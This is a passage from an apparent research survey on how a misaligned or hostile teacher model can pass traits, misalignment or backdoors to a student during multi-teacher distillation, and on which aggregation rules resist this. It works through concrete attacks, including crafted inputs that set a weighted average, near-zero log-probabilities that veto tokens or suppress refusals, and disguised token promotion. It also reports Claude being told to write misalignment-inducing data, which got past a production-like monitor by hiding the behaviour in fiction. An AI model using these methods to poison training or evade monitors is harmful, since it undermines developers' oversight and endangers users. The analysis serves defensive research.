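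The theorem also allows zero transfer. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which is mainly about quantum networks, Zhang and Chen (2026) also tested ordinary classifiers for comparison. They trained a model on digits and clothing, then created a teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the clean model and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on essentially none of the swap. A very narrow fully connected network passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. Transfer was strong when students could match extra outputs on noise, but it weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point.

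Most of the language-model experiments use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning only with this kind of low-rank training, and Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight, made it easier. The digit experiment trained every weight and still showed transfer, so LoRA can't be necessary in general. Still, the risk may be lower than the published figures for a developer who trains all of a language model's weights.

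### Which tokens carry the trait

Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. Training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out mostly removed it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the five most informative tokens in each sequence held about 71% of the difference between a malicious teacher and a neutral one, and about 67% for an owl-loving teacher. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary on-policy distillation can work with under 1.5% of tokens.

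An earlier explanation was token entanglement, in which raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers because the model's output layer links them. The evidence that this is the main cause is weak. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found only a small effect for preferences carried by numbers. Zhao and Zhong's entanglement-based measures predicted transfer poorly across twelve settings. The shift that the teacher's instruction causes in its internal activations predicted transfer better, with correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.81. That fits the steering-vector account, in which the student learns to add roughly the same shift to its own activations.

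Training on numbers may change a model's behaviour even when no teacher generated them. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers and changed the models' stated favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the loss. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds, so there is probably no fixed list of suspicious numbers to screen for.

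### Misaligned teachers

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran the experiment closest to the case of a misaligned specialist. They fine-tuned each teacher on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, which made it misaligned on other subjects too. The student started from the same aligned model as the teachers and trained on either 1,200 harmless prompts covering many subjects or 7,500 mathematics problems. A judge model then counted how many answers to medical and sports questions were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

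For Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The students fell in between:

| How the student trained | General prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's text and full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The student trained with the simplest version of OPD never saw the teacher's text, yet it became about ten times as likely as the original model to give a misaligned answer. Askin and colleagues also tried deleting misaligned student responses before each update. This removed 15–20% of the samples and made no difference, much as Fu and colleagues found for triggered backdoors.

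Training on mathematics problems alone made the student's answers to medical and sports questions three to five times as likely to be misaligned (see the mathematics column). The rate was 21.8% even when the text was the dataset's own correct solutions and the misaligned teacher supplied only probabilities. Developers who combine specialists therefore can't rely on sending each prompt to one teacher by field, as MiMo-V2-Flash does, to confine a teacher's flaws to its field.

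The teacher's probabilities mattered much more than which model wrote the text. With Qwen3 14B, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring produced an average misalignment rate of 52.8% on text from its own kind of model and 51.7% on text from a model misaligned on sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates for the two kinds of text were 12.8% and 16.4%. Screening the text would do little to stop a signal carried by the probabilities. These students also trained with LoRA, so the effect sizes may not carry over to full training.

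Other work supports the on-policy result. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that about 5,000 student-written samples were enough to make every student more likely than a matched control to name its teacher's favourite animal. The median increases in probability ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits passed to the student through the scores a judge model gave its outputs. A biased judge may therefore pose much the same problem as a biased teacher.

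### Harmful text that passes screening

Bad training data can also get past a filter even when it is readable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

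The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one defence. An ordinary misaligned teacher would not have the monitor to practise on, but an attacker who controls a teacher might have it or a similar one. Because the harmful lesson is in the content of the stories, passing it on probably depends less on the teacher and student sharing a starting model than it would with number sequences, although this is a guess.

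### What the theory implies for several teachers

There seems to be no published test of subliminal learning with several teachers, so what follows is inference from the one-teacher theory. Suppose all the teachers started from the student's weights and score the same prompts. Let teacher i have weight wᵢ and a change in weights aᵢ, and let h be the hostile teacher's change. The student's first step is a weighted sum of pulls:

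Student's step = η JᵀJ Σ wᵢaᵢ

Overlap with h = η [w_h‖Jh‖² + Σ wᵢ(Jh)·(Jaᵢ)], summing over the honest teachers

The hostile teacher's term is still never negative, but the honest teachers' terms can have either sign, so the theorem's guarantee holds for the pool as a whole and not for each member. Honest teachers cancel the hostile teacher's pull at the first step only if their training happened to shift the outputs in the opposite direction. If their skills are unrelated to the trait, they cancel none of it, and the pull is proportional to the hostile teacher's weight.

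Honest teachers matter more later, because they pull the student back once it has moved. Let x be how far the student has gone towards the hostile teacher's trait, from 0 at the start to 1 for a full match, and assume that the honest teachers all sit at 0. When teachers score separate prompts, let w be the hostile teacher's share of them. Let s be how strongly its prompts reveal the trait in a model's outputs, and r how strongly the other prompts do. The pulls balance at:

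x = ws / [ws + (1 − w)r]

If five equally weighted teachers all score every prompt, s and r are equal and the student stops at 0.2. Routing prompts to teachers by field can give very different results. A hostile teacher with a fifth of the prompts takes the student to 0.5 if its prompts reveal the trait four times as strongly as the others, and to only 0.06 if they reveal it a quarter as strongly. If the other prompts don't reveal the trait at all, x reaches 1 whatever the hostile teacher's share, though a smaller share takes longer. Askin and colleagues saw much more transfer through general prompts than through mathematics prompts, so a misaligned teacher for general conversation is probably more dangerous than a misaligned mathematics teacher with the same share.

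This model treats the trait as one direction in the weights and assumes that outputs change in proportion to movement along it. However, a student that moves a fifth of the way towards a misaligned teacher may not give a fifth as many misaligned answers. There is some evidence that an aligned teacher can pull a student back. Askin and colleagues found that one returned misaligned students almost to their original behaviour under all three training methods. But it was the students' only teacher at that stage, so no misaligned teacher was influencing them at the same time.

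Zhao and Zhong came closest to testing competing influences when they gave a single teacher two favourite colours. When the two preferences shifted the teacher's activations in opposing directions, one colour ended above the control and the other below it in 58% of pairs, compared with 22% when the shifts were similar. Competing influences would produce that pattern. It is less certain that clean data simply dilutes the effect of poisoned data, because Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that adding clean data sometimes makes poisoned data more effective.

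## What do breakdown points and Byzantine aggregation results guarantee?

A developer who combines several teachers wants the target that the uncorrupted ones would have given together, but doesn't know which ones are corrupted. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the late 1960s, and distributed computing researchers have since proved limits on what any combination rule can do. These results only partly carry over to distillation, because most of them concern quantities with no upper limit, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

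### Breakdown points of five numbers

David Donoho and Peter Huber defined the finite-sample breakdown point in 1983 as the smallest share of values whose replacement can move an estimate without limit. The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean and median of 4.

- **Mean.** If an attacker replaces the 6 with x, the mean becomes (14 + x)/5. Sending 4,986 makes it 1,000, and there is no ceiling. The breakdown point is 1/5, or 1/n for n numbers.
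- **Maximum.** Replacing the 6 with 1,000 makes the maximum 1,000, so the breakdown point is also 1/n. Any rule that follows the most extreme input has this weakness.
- **Median.** An attacker who replaces two numbers can move the median only between 2 and 6, the range of the original list. With three replacements the list could be 2, 3, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000, and the median is whatever the attacker wants. The breakdown point is 3/5.

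Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted inputs that an estimate can tolerate. Loh (2023) uses this convention in *Robust statistics*. Under it, the mean has a breakdown point of 0, and the median of five numbers has a breakdown point of 2/5.

Teachers supply long lists of numbers, so the median must be extended to many dimensions. Shin and Oh (2025), in *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces*, start from the fact that the mean minimises the total squared distance to the data and the median minimises the total distance. The geometric median is the point that minimises the total distance to the data in any number of dimensions.

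The geometric median is robust because each data point in effect pulls the estimate towards itself with strength 1, however far away it is, whereas with the mean the pull grows with distance. If the estimate were very far from the honest points, they would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, with a combined strength close to their number. The corrupted points could pull it outwards with a combined strength of at most their own number. As long as honest points are the majority, the estimate therefore can't settle that far from them.

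Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, put the breakdown point of the geometric median at about one half, or 3/5 for five points. Shin and Oh found a gap in the proof. An even number of points may have several geometric medians, and some ways of choosing among them raise the number of corrupted points needed for breakdown by one. The original value holds for an odd number of points. In one dimension, Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a class of estimators has a breakdown point of one half, provided that each point's pull on the estimate is symmetric, never weakens with distance, and is bounded.

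### Why no rule survives a hostile half

Suppose a server receives 2, 3, 1,002 and 1,003 from four participants, two of them hostile. The honest pair could be the first two or the last two. A rule that treats participants alike gives the same output either way, because it receives the same four numbers. The pairs average 2.5 and 1,002.5, so the output is at least 500 away from one of those averages. The attackers can make that distance as large as they like by sending more extreme numbers.

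A rule can avoid breaking down by ignoring its inputs or capping every output at 10, but it is then useless when the honest values are near 1,000. Statisticians therefore usually compare rules that move with the data, so that adding 100 to every input adds 100 to the output. Loh notes that no such rule has a higher breakdown point than the median.

In a pool of two teachers, one hostile teacher is already half the pool, so no combination rule can protect the student by comparing the two. Comparison is also impossible when each prompt is routed to a single specialist. In either case the developer needs outside information, such as a teacher known to be clean. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, point out that defences based on trust scores typically require the server to hold clean data, which is often unavailable.

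### One Byzantine participant can control a weighted average

In distributed computing, a Byzantine participant may send any values. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to training. In each round, n workers estimate a gradient from data and send it to a server, which combines the gradients and updates the model. Up to f workers are Byzantine. They know the combination rule and everyone else's gradients, and they can coordinate.

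Most hostile teachers would be weaker than a Byzantine participant. An attacker usually fixes a teacher's weights before distillation begins and can't see what the other teachers output for each token. A guarantee against Byzantine participants therefore covers more attacks than a developer needs it to, and an impossibility proof may rely on an attack that a real teacher can't carry out.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no linear combination with fixed non-zero weights tolerates even one Byzantine worker. Let the inputs be V₁ to Vₙ, with weights λ₁ to λₙ. An attacker who controls Vₙ and wants the output U sends:

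Vₙ = [U − (λ₁V₁ + … + λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)] / λₙ

Substituting this into the weighted sum gives U. For example, if the honest inputs are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and every weight is 1/5, an attacker that wants an output of 100 sends 486. Reducing the attacker's weight only forces it to send a larger number. A weight of zero would stop it, but the developer would already have to know which participant to exclude. The proof assumes that the weights don't depend on the inputs, so it doesn't cover confidence weighting.

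### Krum, trimmed mean and geometric median

Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that, instead of averaging, picks the input with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Suppose the honest inputs are 2, 3 and 4, and the attackers send 991 and 250. The average of all five is 250, and the average always minimises total squared distance, so the rule picks 250.

**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues designed to fix this, ignores distant inputs:

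1. For each input, find the n − f − 2 other inputs closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the input's score.
3. Output the input with the lowest score.

With f = 1 and inputs 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, Krum scores each input against its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 5, 2, 2, 5 and about two million, and the tie between 3 and 4 goes to the lower-numbered participant. But if the attacker sends 4.5 instead of 1,000, Krum picks the hostile input, because its score of 0.5 is the lowest of the five. An attacker can get its input picked by staying close to the honest inputs, which also limits the harm it can do.

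Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers, so it needs five participants to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) includes one more neighbour in Krum's score, which extends the guarantee to any minority of attackers. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring inputs instead of selecting only the lowest.

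Krum compares whole vectors, so it can select a long vector that matches the honest average in every coordinate except one, where an attacker has put a large error. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) describes this attack and a rule called Bulyan, which counters it by selecting inputs with Krum and then trimming each coordinate. Under the paper's limit, Bulyan needs seven participants to tolerate one attacker, so a pool of five teachers is too small.

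**Trimmed mean** works on one coordinate at a time:

1. Sort the values.
2. Drop the f largest and the f smallest.
3. Average the rest.

With f = 1, trimming the lowest and highest of the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000 leaves 3, 4 and 5, whose average is 4. If the developer planned for one attacker and there are two, an attacker's value can remain after trimming, so the breakdown point is (f + 1)/n.

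Trimming each token's probabilities separately can produce an invalid target. Suppose three teachers are each certain of a different token. At most one teacher gives any token a nonzero probability, so trimming the highest and lowest values leaves 0 for every token. The result can't be rescaled into a probability distribution. A coordinate-by-coordinate median has the same problem.

**Geometric median** has no direct formula in general, but a simple procedure usually finds it:

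1. Start from the average.
2. Weight each input by one divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Take the weighted average as the new estimate, and repeat until it stops moving.

For the same five inputs, the estimate starts at 202.8, falls to about 62 after one step, and then approaches 4. The weights are never negative and the final step is an average, so combining probability distributions always gives a valid distribution.

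### What disagreement among honest participants costs

A robust rule has to tolerate some difference between participants, and an attacker can hide within that tolerance. Researchers measure the cost with a robustness coefficient κ. A rule has coefficient κ if, whichever n − f participants are honest,

‖output − honest mean‖² ≤ κ × honest variance

where the honest variance is the average squared distance of the honest inputs from their mean. If the honest inputs are identical, the variance is zero and the output must equal their common value. The four honest teachers in the introduction's five-teacher example agree exactly, so any rule with a finite κ for one attacker returns their distribution, and the hostile teacher's sway is zero.

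When teachers differ, as real ones do, some error is unavoidable. Suppose four participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the 1 is hostile, the four honest inputs agree and the rule must output 0. The rule receives the same inputs if the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is hostile, so it must still output 0. In that case the honest mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so the squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. No rule can therefore have a κ below 1/3 when one participant in five may be hostile. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit as f/(n − 2f) for f hostile participants out of n.

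That example resembles a pool of specialist teachers, where the participant that sends 1 could be the mathematics teacher and the only one that gives the correct answer. A rule that protects against a single hostile teacher will also discard the answer of a single expert.

Common rules fall short of this limit. For one attacker in five, Bareilles and colleagues' bounds put κ between 1 and 7.8 for the version of Krum with the extra neighbour, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum averaging four inputs. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule has the better worst case for a pool this small. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it.

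*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) improves existing rules with a step called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each input with the average of its n − f nearest inputs, including itself. If the honest inputs are 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the hostile one is 1,000, each honest input becomes 3.5 and the hostile one becomes 253. The median is then 3.5, which equals the mean of the honest inputs.

Training repeats the combination step many times, and the errors can accumulate. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, described honest disagreement with two constants, G and B, such that throughout training

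honest variance of gradients ≤ G² + B² × ‖average honest gradient‖²

G covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, because the model suits the honest participants as a group but not individually. B covers disagreement that grows with the average gradient, for example because some participants push much harder than others. Allouah and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a loss within ε of the honest participants' best only if

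f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/8μ) × G² × f / [n − (2 + B²)f]

where μ is the least curvature of the loss. The result is for convex losses, but a similar limit applies to the non-convex losses of neural networks, with the squared size of the remaining gradient in place of ε. The last factor grows quickly in a small pool:

| B² | Breakdown point | Factor, one hostile in five | Factor, one hostile in ten |
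|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1/5 | No guarantee | 0.20 |

The proof uses two groups of f participants that favor different models, plus a middle group that only weakly prefers one of those models. The server can't tell which of the two groups is hostile. If the middle group's preference is weak enough, the server's problem is nearly as hard as if half the participants were hostile. Something similar could happen in distillation. On a mathematics prompt, a pool of ten teachers might contain one honest mathematics specialist, one hostile teacher and eight others with little to contribute. The hostile teacher would be only 10% of the pool, but those eight would do little to outvote it.

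A rough calculation shows how far specialisation could lower the breakdown point. Suppose four honest specialists push the student's weights in orthogonal directions, each with strength 1. Their average has a squared length of 1/4, and the variance around it is 3/4, three times as large. If B² had to be 3 to cover this ratio, the breakdown point would be 1/5, and one hostile teacher among five would void the guarantee. Adding more such specialists wouldn't help, because with n − 1 of them the ratio is n − 2 and the breakdown point is 1/n, which one hostile teacher still reaches. Specialists that started as copies of one model probably overlap more than this, so the actual breakdown point may be higher. Nobody seems to have measured B for a pool of language-model teachers.

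In the closest experiment, which used handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier with ten honest workers, each given images of a single digit, and added one to nine attackers that reversed their gradients. They tested Krum, trimmed mean, geometric median and coordinate-wise median, all with nearest neighbour mixing. Every rule failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the workers, well below the classical breakdown point of one half.

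In 2026, Ruan and colleagues proved that an error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable for the standard training methods if the developer knows only the aggregation rule's κ. Momentum, which averages each worker's recent gradients, removes the error from random sampling but not the error from real differences between workers. In their experiments with 17 workers holding very different data, models trained with robust rules did worse than models trained with plain averaging, even when every worker was honest.

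Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about B. In the regression problems studied in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, the B² term shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh samples each participant uses per round. With enough data, their guarantee holds for any hostile minority, but real differences between honest participants still leave an error proportional to κ, however much data there is. Their analysis assumes that participants' inputs have the same basic statistics, which would not hold for specialists that each see prompts from a different field. More prompts would therefore probably reduce disagreement caused by limited sampling, but not disagreement caused by the specialists' different expertise.

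These training guarantees all concern average loss, which is a poor measure of a backdoor because bad behaviour on a small fraction of prompts barely changes it. Fu and colleagues transferred a backdoor with triggers in only 0.5% of prompts. A rule that combines the teachers' predictions separately for each token avoids this problem because it also applies in full to the triggered prompts.

### Why probabilities need a different measure

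Combining predictions instead of weights also limits what an attacker can send. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) compares sharing model weights with sharing class probabilities. By Blanchard and colleagues' argument, one hostile participant can set an average of weights to any value. But two probability distributions are at most √2 apart in Euclidean distance, so if a fraction α of participants is hostile, averaging predictions changes the student's gradient by at most √2 × C × α, where C depends on the student and the data. If one in five participants is hostile, this bound is about 0.28C.

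The classical breakdown point is almost no use for measuring the robustness of such an average. The average can't go to infinity even if all five teachers are corrupted, so by the usual definition it never breaks down. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives a definition for quantities with boundaries, under which an estimate breaks down when it can get arbitrarily close to the edge of its range. Next-token probabilities reach that edge when some token has a probability of zero. If every uncorrupted teacher gives every token some probability, an average reaches the edge only when all the teachers are corrupted. An attacker can change the student's answer long before any probability reaches zero, so this definition doesn't measure the harm that matters here either.

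Log-probabilities, by contrast, have no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. A developer who averages the teachers' log-probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one is using a logarithmic pool, and the impossibility proof applies in full. An attacker who knows the honest teachers' outputs and controls a single teacher with any fixed non-zero weight can make the pool match any target that gives every token some probability. The attacker calculates the log-probabilities it needs from the formula for Vₙ, then subtracts a constant so that its own probabilities sum to one, and rescaling the pool cancels that constant. Minimising a fixed-weight sum of reverse KL divergences, the formula in DeepSeek-V4's description, pulls the student towards the same pool. A developer can restore a limit by clipping very low log-probabilities.

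For bounded targets, decision breakdown is a more useful measure. It is the smallest fraction of the total weight that hostile teachers need in order to change which token or class the combined target ranks first. *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* describes a precedent in statistics, where some earlier definitions say that an estimator breaks down when it enters a chosen critical region. For decision breakdown, that region contains every distribution whose top token or class differs from that of the honest target.

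For an average, the calculation is short. Let m be the honest teachers' margin, the average probability they give their top token minus the average they give the attacker's token. A hostile share w of the weight does best by putting all its probability on the attacker's token, which overtakes the top token when (1 − w)m < w. The threshold is:

w = m / (1 + m)

In the five-teacher example, A leads C by 0.6, so an attacker who wants C to win needs more than 37.5% of the weight, or at least two of the five teachers. Promoting B, which trails A by 0.5, requires just over a third of the weight. The threshold never exceeds one half, even when the honest teachers are certain. By contrast, the decision breakdown point of an unclipped logarithmic pool is 1/n, because one teacher can choose the winner.

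Disagreement among honest teachers also reduces the weight a hostile teacher needs to change the top token. Suppose one specialist gives the correct token A a probability of 0.9 and C 0.05, while three less capable teachers give A 0.3 and C 0.4. On average, A leads C by about 0.14, so a hostile teacher with about 12% of the total weight can put C first by giving it a probability of 1. With five equally weighted teachers, one hostile teacher can change the top token whenever that token's average lead among the other four is below 0.25.

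Margins also vary within a response. If honest teachers open with a refusal 95% of the time and with a particular compliant phrase 3% of the time, an attacker needs 48% of the weight to make that phrase the most likely opening. In the middle of a sentence, where several words may fit almost equally well, one teacher with very little weight could change the top choice, and every later token depends on the word the student wrote.

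## How far can one teacher move an average?

The two common kinds of average differ greatly in how far one hostile teacher can move the student's target. In the linear pool, an arithmetic mean of the teachers' probabilities, a hostile teacher can move the target by at most its own weight. In the logarithmic pool, a geometric mean, it can move the target almost all the way to the attacker's choice. Developers may choose between the two without thinking about it, because the direction of the KL divergence determines which average the student learns.

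### How the loss determines the average

Suppose several teachers score the same token. Teacher i gives token v probability pᵢ(v), and the student gives it q(v). Each teacher has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one. The usual multi-teacher loss is the weighted sum of the divergences between the student and each teacher.

For forward KL, write L(v) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(v) for the linear pool. Splitting each ln(pᵢ/q) into ln(pᵢ/L) + ln(L/q) turns the loss into two parts:

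Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ || q) = Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ || L) + KL(L || q)

The first part measures how much the teachers disagree, and the student can't change it. The second part is zero only when q equals L, so a student that minimises the loss reproduces the linear pool.

For reverse KL, the loss averages the logarithms of the teachers' probabilities. Write G(v) = (1/Z) Π pᵢ(v)^wᵢ for the logarithmic pool, where Z is the sum of the products over all tokens. Then:

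Σ wᵢ KL(q || pᵢ) = KL(q || G) − ln Z

The student can't change Z either, so it minimises this loss by reproducing G. Both results are standard in research on combining expert forecasts. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* derives the two pools from the two directions of KL, and *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives the identities in this form.

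With the same weights, a hostile teacher has the same influence whether the student trains on the linear pool or on the sum of forward KLs. By the first identity, the two losses differ only by the disagreement term, so they have the same gradient. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, recommend the linear pool over the sum because they expect it to converge faster and to avoid conflicts between teachers, but the first identity suggests that it has neither advantage.

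On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, so averaging teachers in it normally produces the logarithmic pool. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng et al., 2026) writes the general loss as a weighted sum of reverse KLs, with routing as the special case where one teacher has all the weight. If the weights are fixed, a teacher keeps its influence however badly it fits the training data. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) makes this point about the standard summed loss.

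### The linear pool limits sway to the teacher's weight

Let H be the honest teachers' average, h the hostile teacher's distribution and w its weight. The linear pool is (1 − w)H + wh, so it differs from the honest target by w(h − H), and:

Sway = w × (total variation distance between h and H) ≤ w

In the five-teacher example, the honest teachers give tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the hostile teacher has a weight of 0.2 and puts all its probability on C, the pooled probabilities are 0.56, 0.16 and 0.28, and the sway is 0.18. A is still the most likely token, but a student that samples from the pooled probabilities produces C nearly three times as often as it would with only honest teachers.

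The previous section's threshold for putting C first, m/(1 + m), is 0.375 here, so one corrupted teacher in five, a share of 0.2, is well below it. Two corrupted teachers would raise C to 0.46 and lower A to 0.42.

The same formula gives the gradient bound that Roux and colleagues proved for averaged predictions, √2 × C × α, where α is the hostile fraction and C is a constant unrelated to token C. For the two most common losses, cross-entropy and squared error, the gradient depends linearly on the target, so moving the target by w(h − H) changes the gradient in proportion. In the example, the target moves by −0.14, −0.04 and +0.18, a distance of 0.23, and a teacher with a fifth of the weight could move it by at most 0.28. Roux and colleagues also show that once training has converged on the averaged predictions, the gradient of the loss on the honest predictions alone is at most √2 × C ×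 α.

This bound is weaker protection than it looks, because the constant may be large and a small remaining gradient doesn't guarantee that the student behaves like a cleanly trained one. Like the training guarantees in the previous section, the bound is also little help in assessing backdoors, because a teacher that has a fifth of the weight and misbehaves on 0.5% of prompts changes the average gradient by at most about 0.0014C.

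### Small shifts can add up over a response

The limit on sway applies to one token at a time. If all the teachers score the same text and the student matches the linear pool at each token, the sway over a response of T tokens can be as high as 1 − (1 − w)^T. For w = 0.2, that is 36% after two tokens and 89% after ten. A hostile teacher reaches this maximum only if it pushes at every position towards tokens that the honest teachers would never write, and the student generates its text by sampling. But an attacker may need only one unusual word early in a response, after which the honest teachers are scoring a continuation that they would not have started.

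The calculation changes if each teacher writes its own responses and the student trains on the mixture. The hostile teacher's sway over whole responses is then at most w, because it writes only a fraction w of them. But within a response, its weight can rise well above w. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the student's target at each point in a response weights every teacher by how likely it was to have written the text so far.

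Suppose the hostile teacher opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 90% of the time and the honest teachers do so 3% of the time. With five equally weighted teachers, a response that begins with "Sure" came from the hostile teacher with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.024), or 88%. A student that has learned this mixture well will usually refuse, but if it begins with "Sure", it will continue almost exactly as the hostile teacher would. A user who can supply the first word of the response could exploit this.

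### In the logarithmic pool, one teacher has a veto

One teacher can move the logarithmic pool further than the linear pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as an arithmetic mean of log-odds, whereas the linear pool is an arithmetic mean of probabilities. Lowering one teacher's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001 barely changes the mean of probabilities but greatly changes the mean of log-odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with two equally weighted forecasts, (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). Their logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97), while their linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75).

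In the extreme case, if one teacher with any weight gives a token zero probability, the pool does too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. Language models don't give exact zeros, but a very small probability works almost as well. Suppose the hostile teacher in the five-teacher example gives A and B one in a million each and the rest to C:

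| Token | Honest probability | Honest part (power 0.8) | Hostile part (power 0.2) | Product | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.752 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.276 | 0.063 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.158 | 1.000 | 0.158 | 0.71 |

C rises from 0.10 to about 0.71, compared with 0.28 in the linear pool, and the sway is 0.61. C wins mainly because the hostile teacher gives A and B very low probabilities, which pull down their pooled probabilities.

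One in a million is an ordinary probability for a language model to assign. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found that an uncorrupted teacher gave an average probability of about 6 in 100 million to opening a tool call on prompts that needed a direct answer.

More honest teachers do help, because they force the attacker to use more extreme probabilities. If the honest teachers favour A over C by a factor of R, the hostile teacher has to favour C over A by more than R^((1−w)/w) to put C ahead. Here R is 7. The table shows the effect of one hostile teacher in pools of different sizes, again with one in a million on A and B for the logarithmic pool:

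| Teachers in the pool | C in the linear pool | C in the logarithmic pool | Factor needed to tie C with A in the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.996 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | About 40 million |

In the linear pool, C comes first only when there are two teachers in total. In the logarithmic pool, a teacher that assigns no probability below one in a million can put C first with about 12.3% of the weight, a third of what it needs in the linear pool. If it can assign lower probabilities, it needs even less weight.

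These are properties of the target, which a student may not reach. Reverse KL pushes only weakly on tokens that the student almost never writes, so C's probability would rise slowly if it started near zero. Suppressing a common token is much easier. Suppose the student already matches the honest teachers and the reward is the weighted average of the teachers' log-ratios, as in the simplest version of OPD. When the student writes A, the hostile teacher adds 0.2 × ln(0.000001/0.7), or −2.7, to the reward. When the student writes C, it adds only 0.2 × ln(1/0.1), or +0.46. The student also writes A 70% of the time, so it receives the penalty often. If A is the start of a refusal, a hostile teacher can suppress the refusal without promoting a particular harmful answer.

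Di and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they proved how fast a student learns each pool. They needed no limit on the teachers' probabilities for forward KL, but for reverse KL they had to assume that every teacher's log-probabilities stay within a fixed distance of a reference model's. Their error bound for reverse KL grows with the square of that distance. A hostile teacher can violate this assumption unless the developer clips its output.

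### A teacher can promote a token without favouring it

In the logarithmic pool, a token can end up with more probability than any teacher gave it. An attacker can use this to hide which token it is promoting. Suppose a fourth token, D, is harmless but out of place, so the honest teachers give it a probability of one in a million. The hostile teacher gives D 0.9, C 0.1, and A and B one in a million each. C is then the only token that no teacher has given a near-zero probability. Its probability in the pool is about 0.61, although no teacher gave it more than 0.1.

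A developer who looked for teachers with an unusual preference for C would miss the hostile one, because it gives C the same probability as the honest teachers do. Its low probabilities for A and B would be the only clue.

Flouro and Chadwick state that a combined probability is always lower than the highest probability any teacher gives, as long as at least one teacher with positive weight gives a lower one. They claim this for any valid way of combining teachers, including geometric means. But their proof assumes a weighted arithmetic mean, and the example with D shows that the claim fails for the logarithmic pool. Their related safety result, that a safety teacher lowers the probability of an unsafe token in proportion to its weight, does hold for the linear pool.

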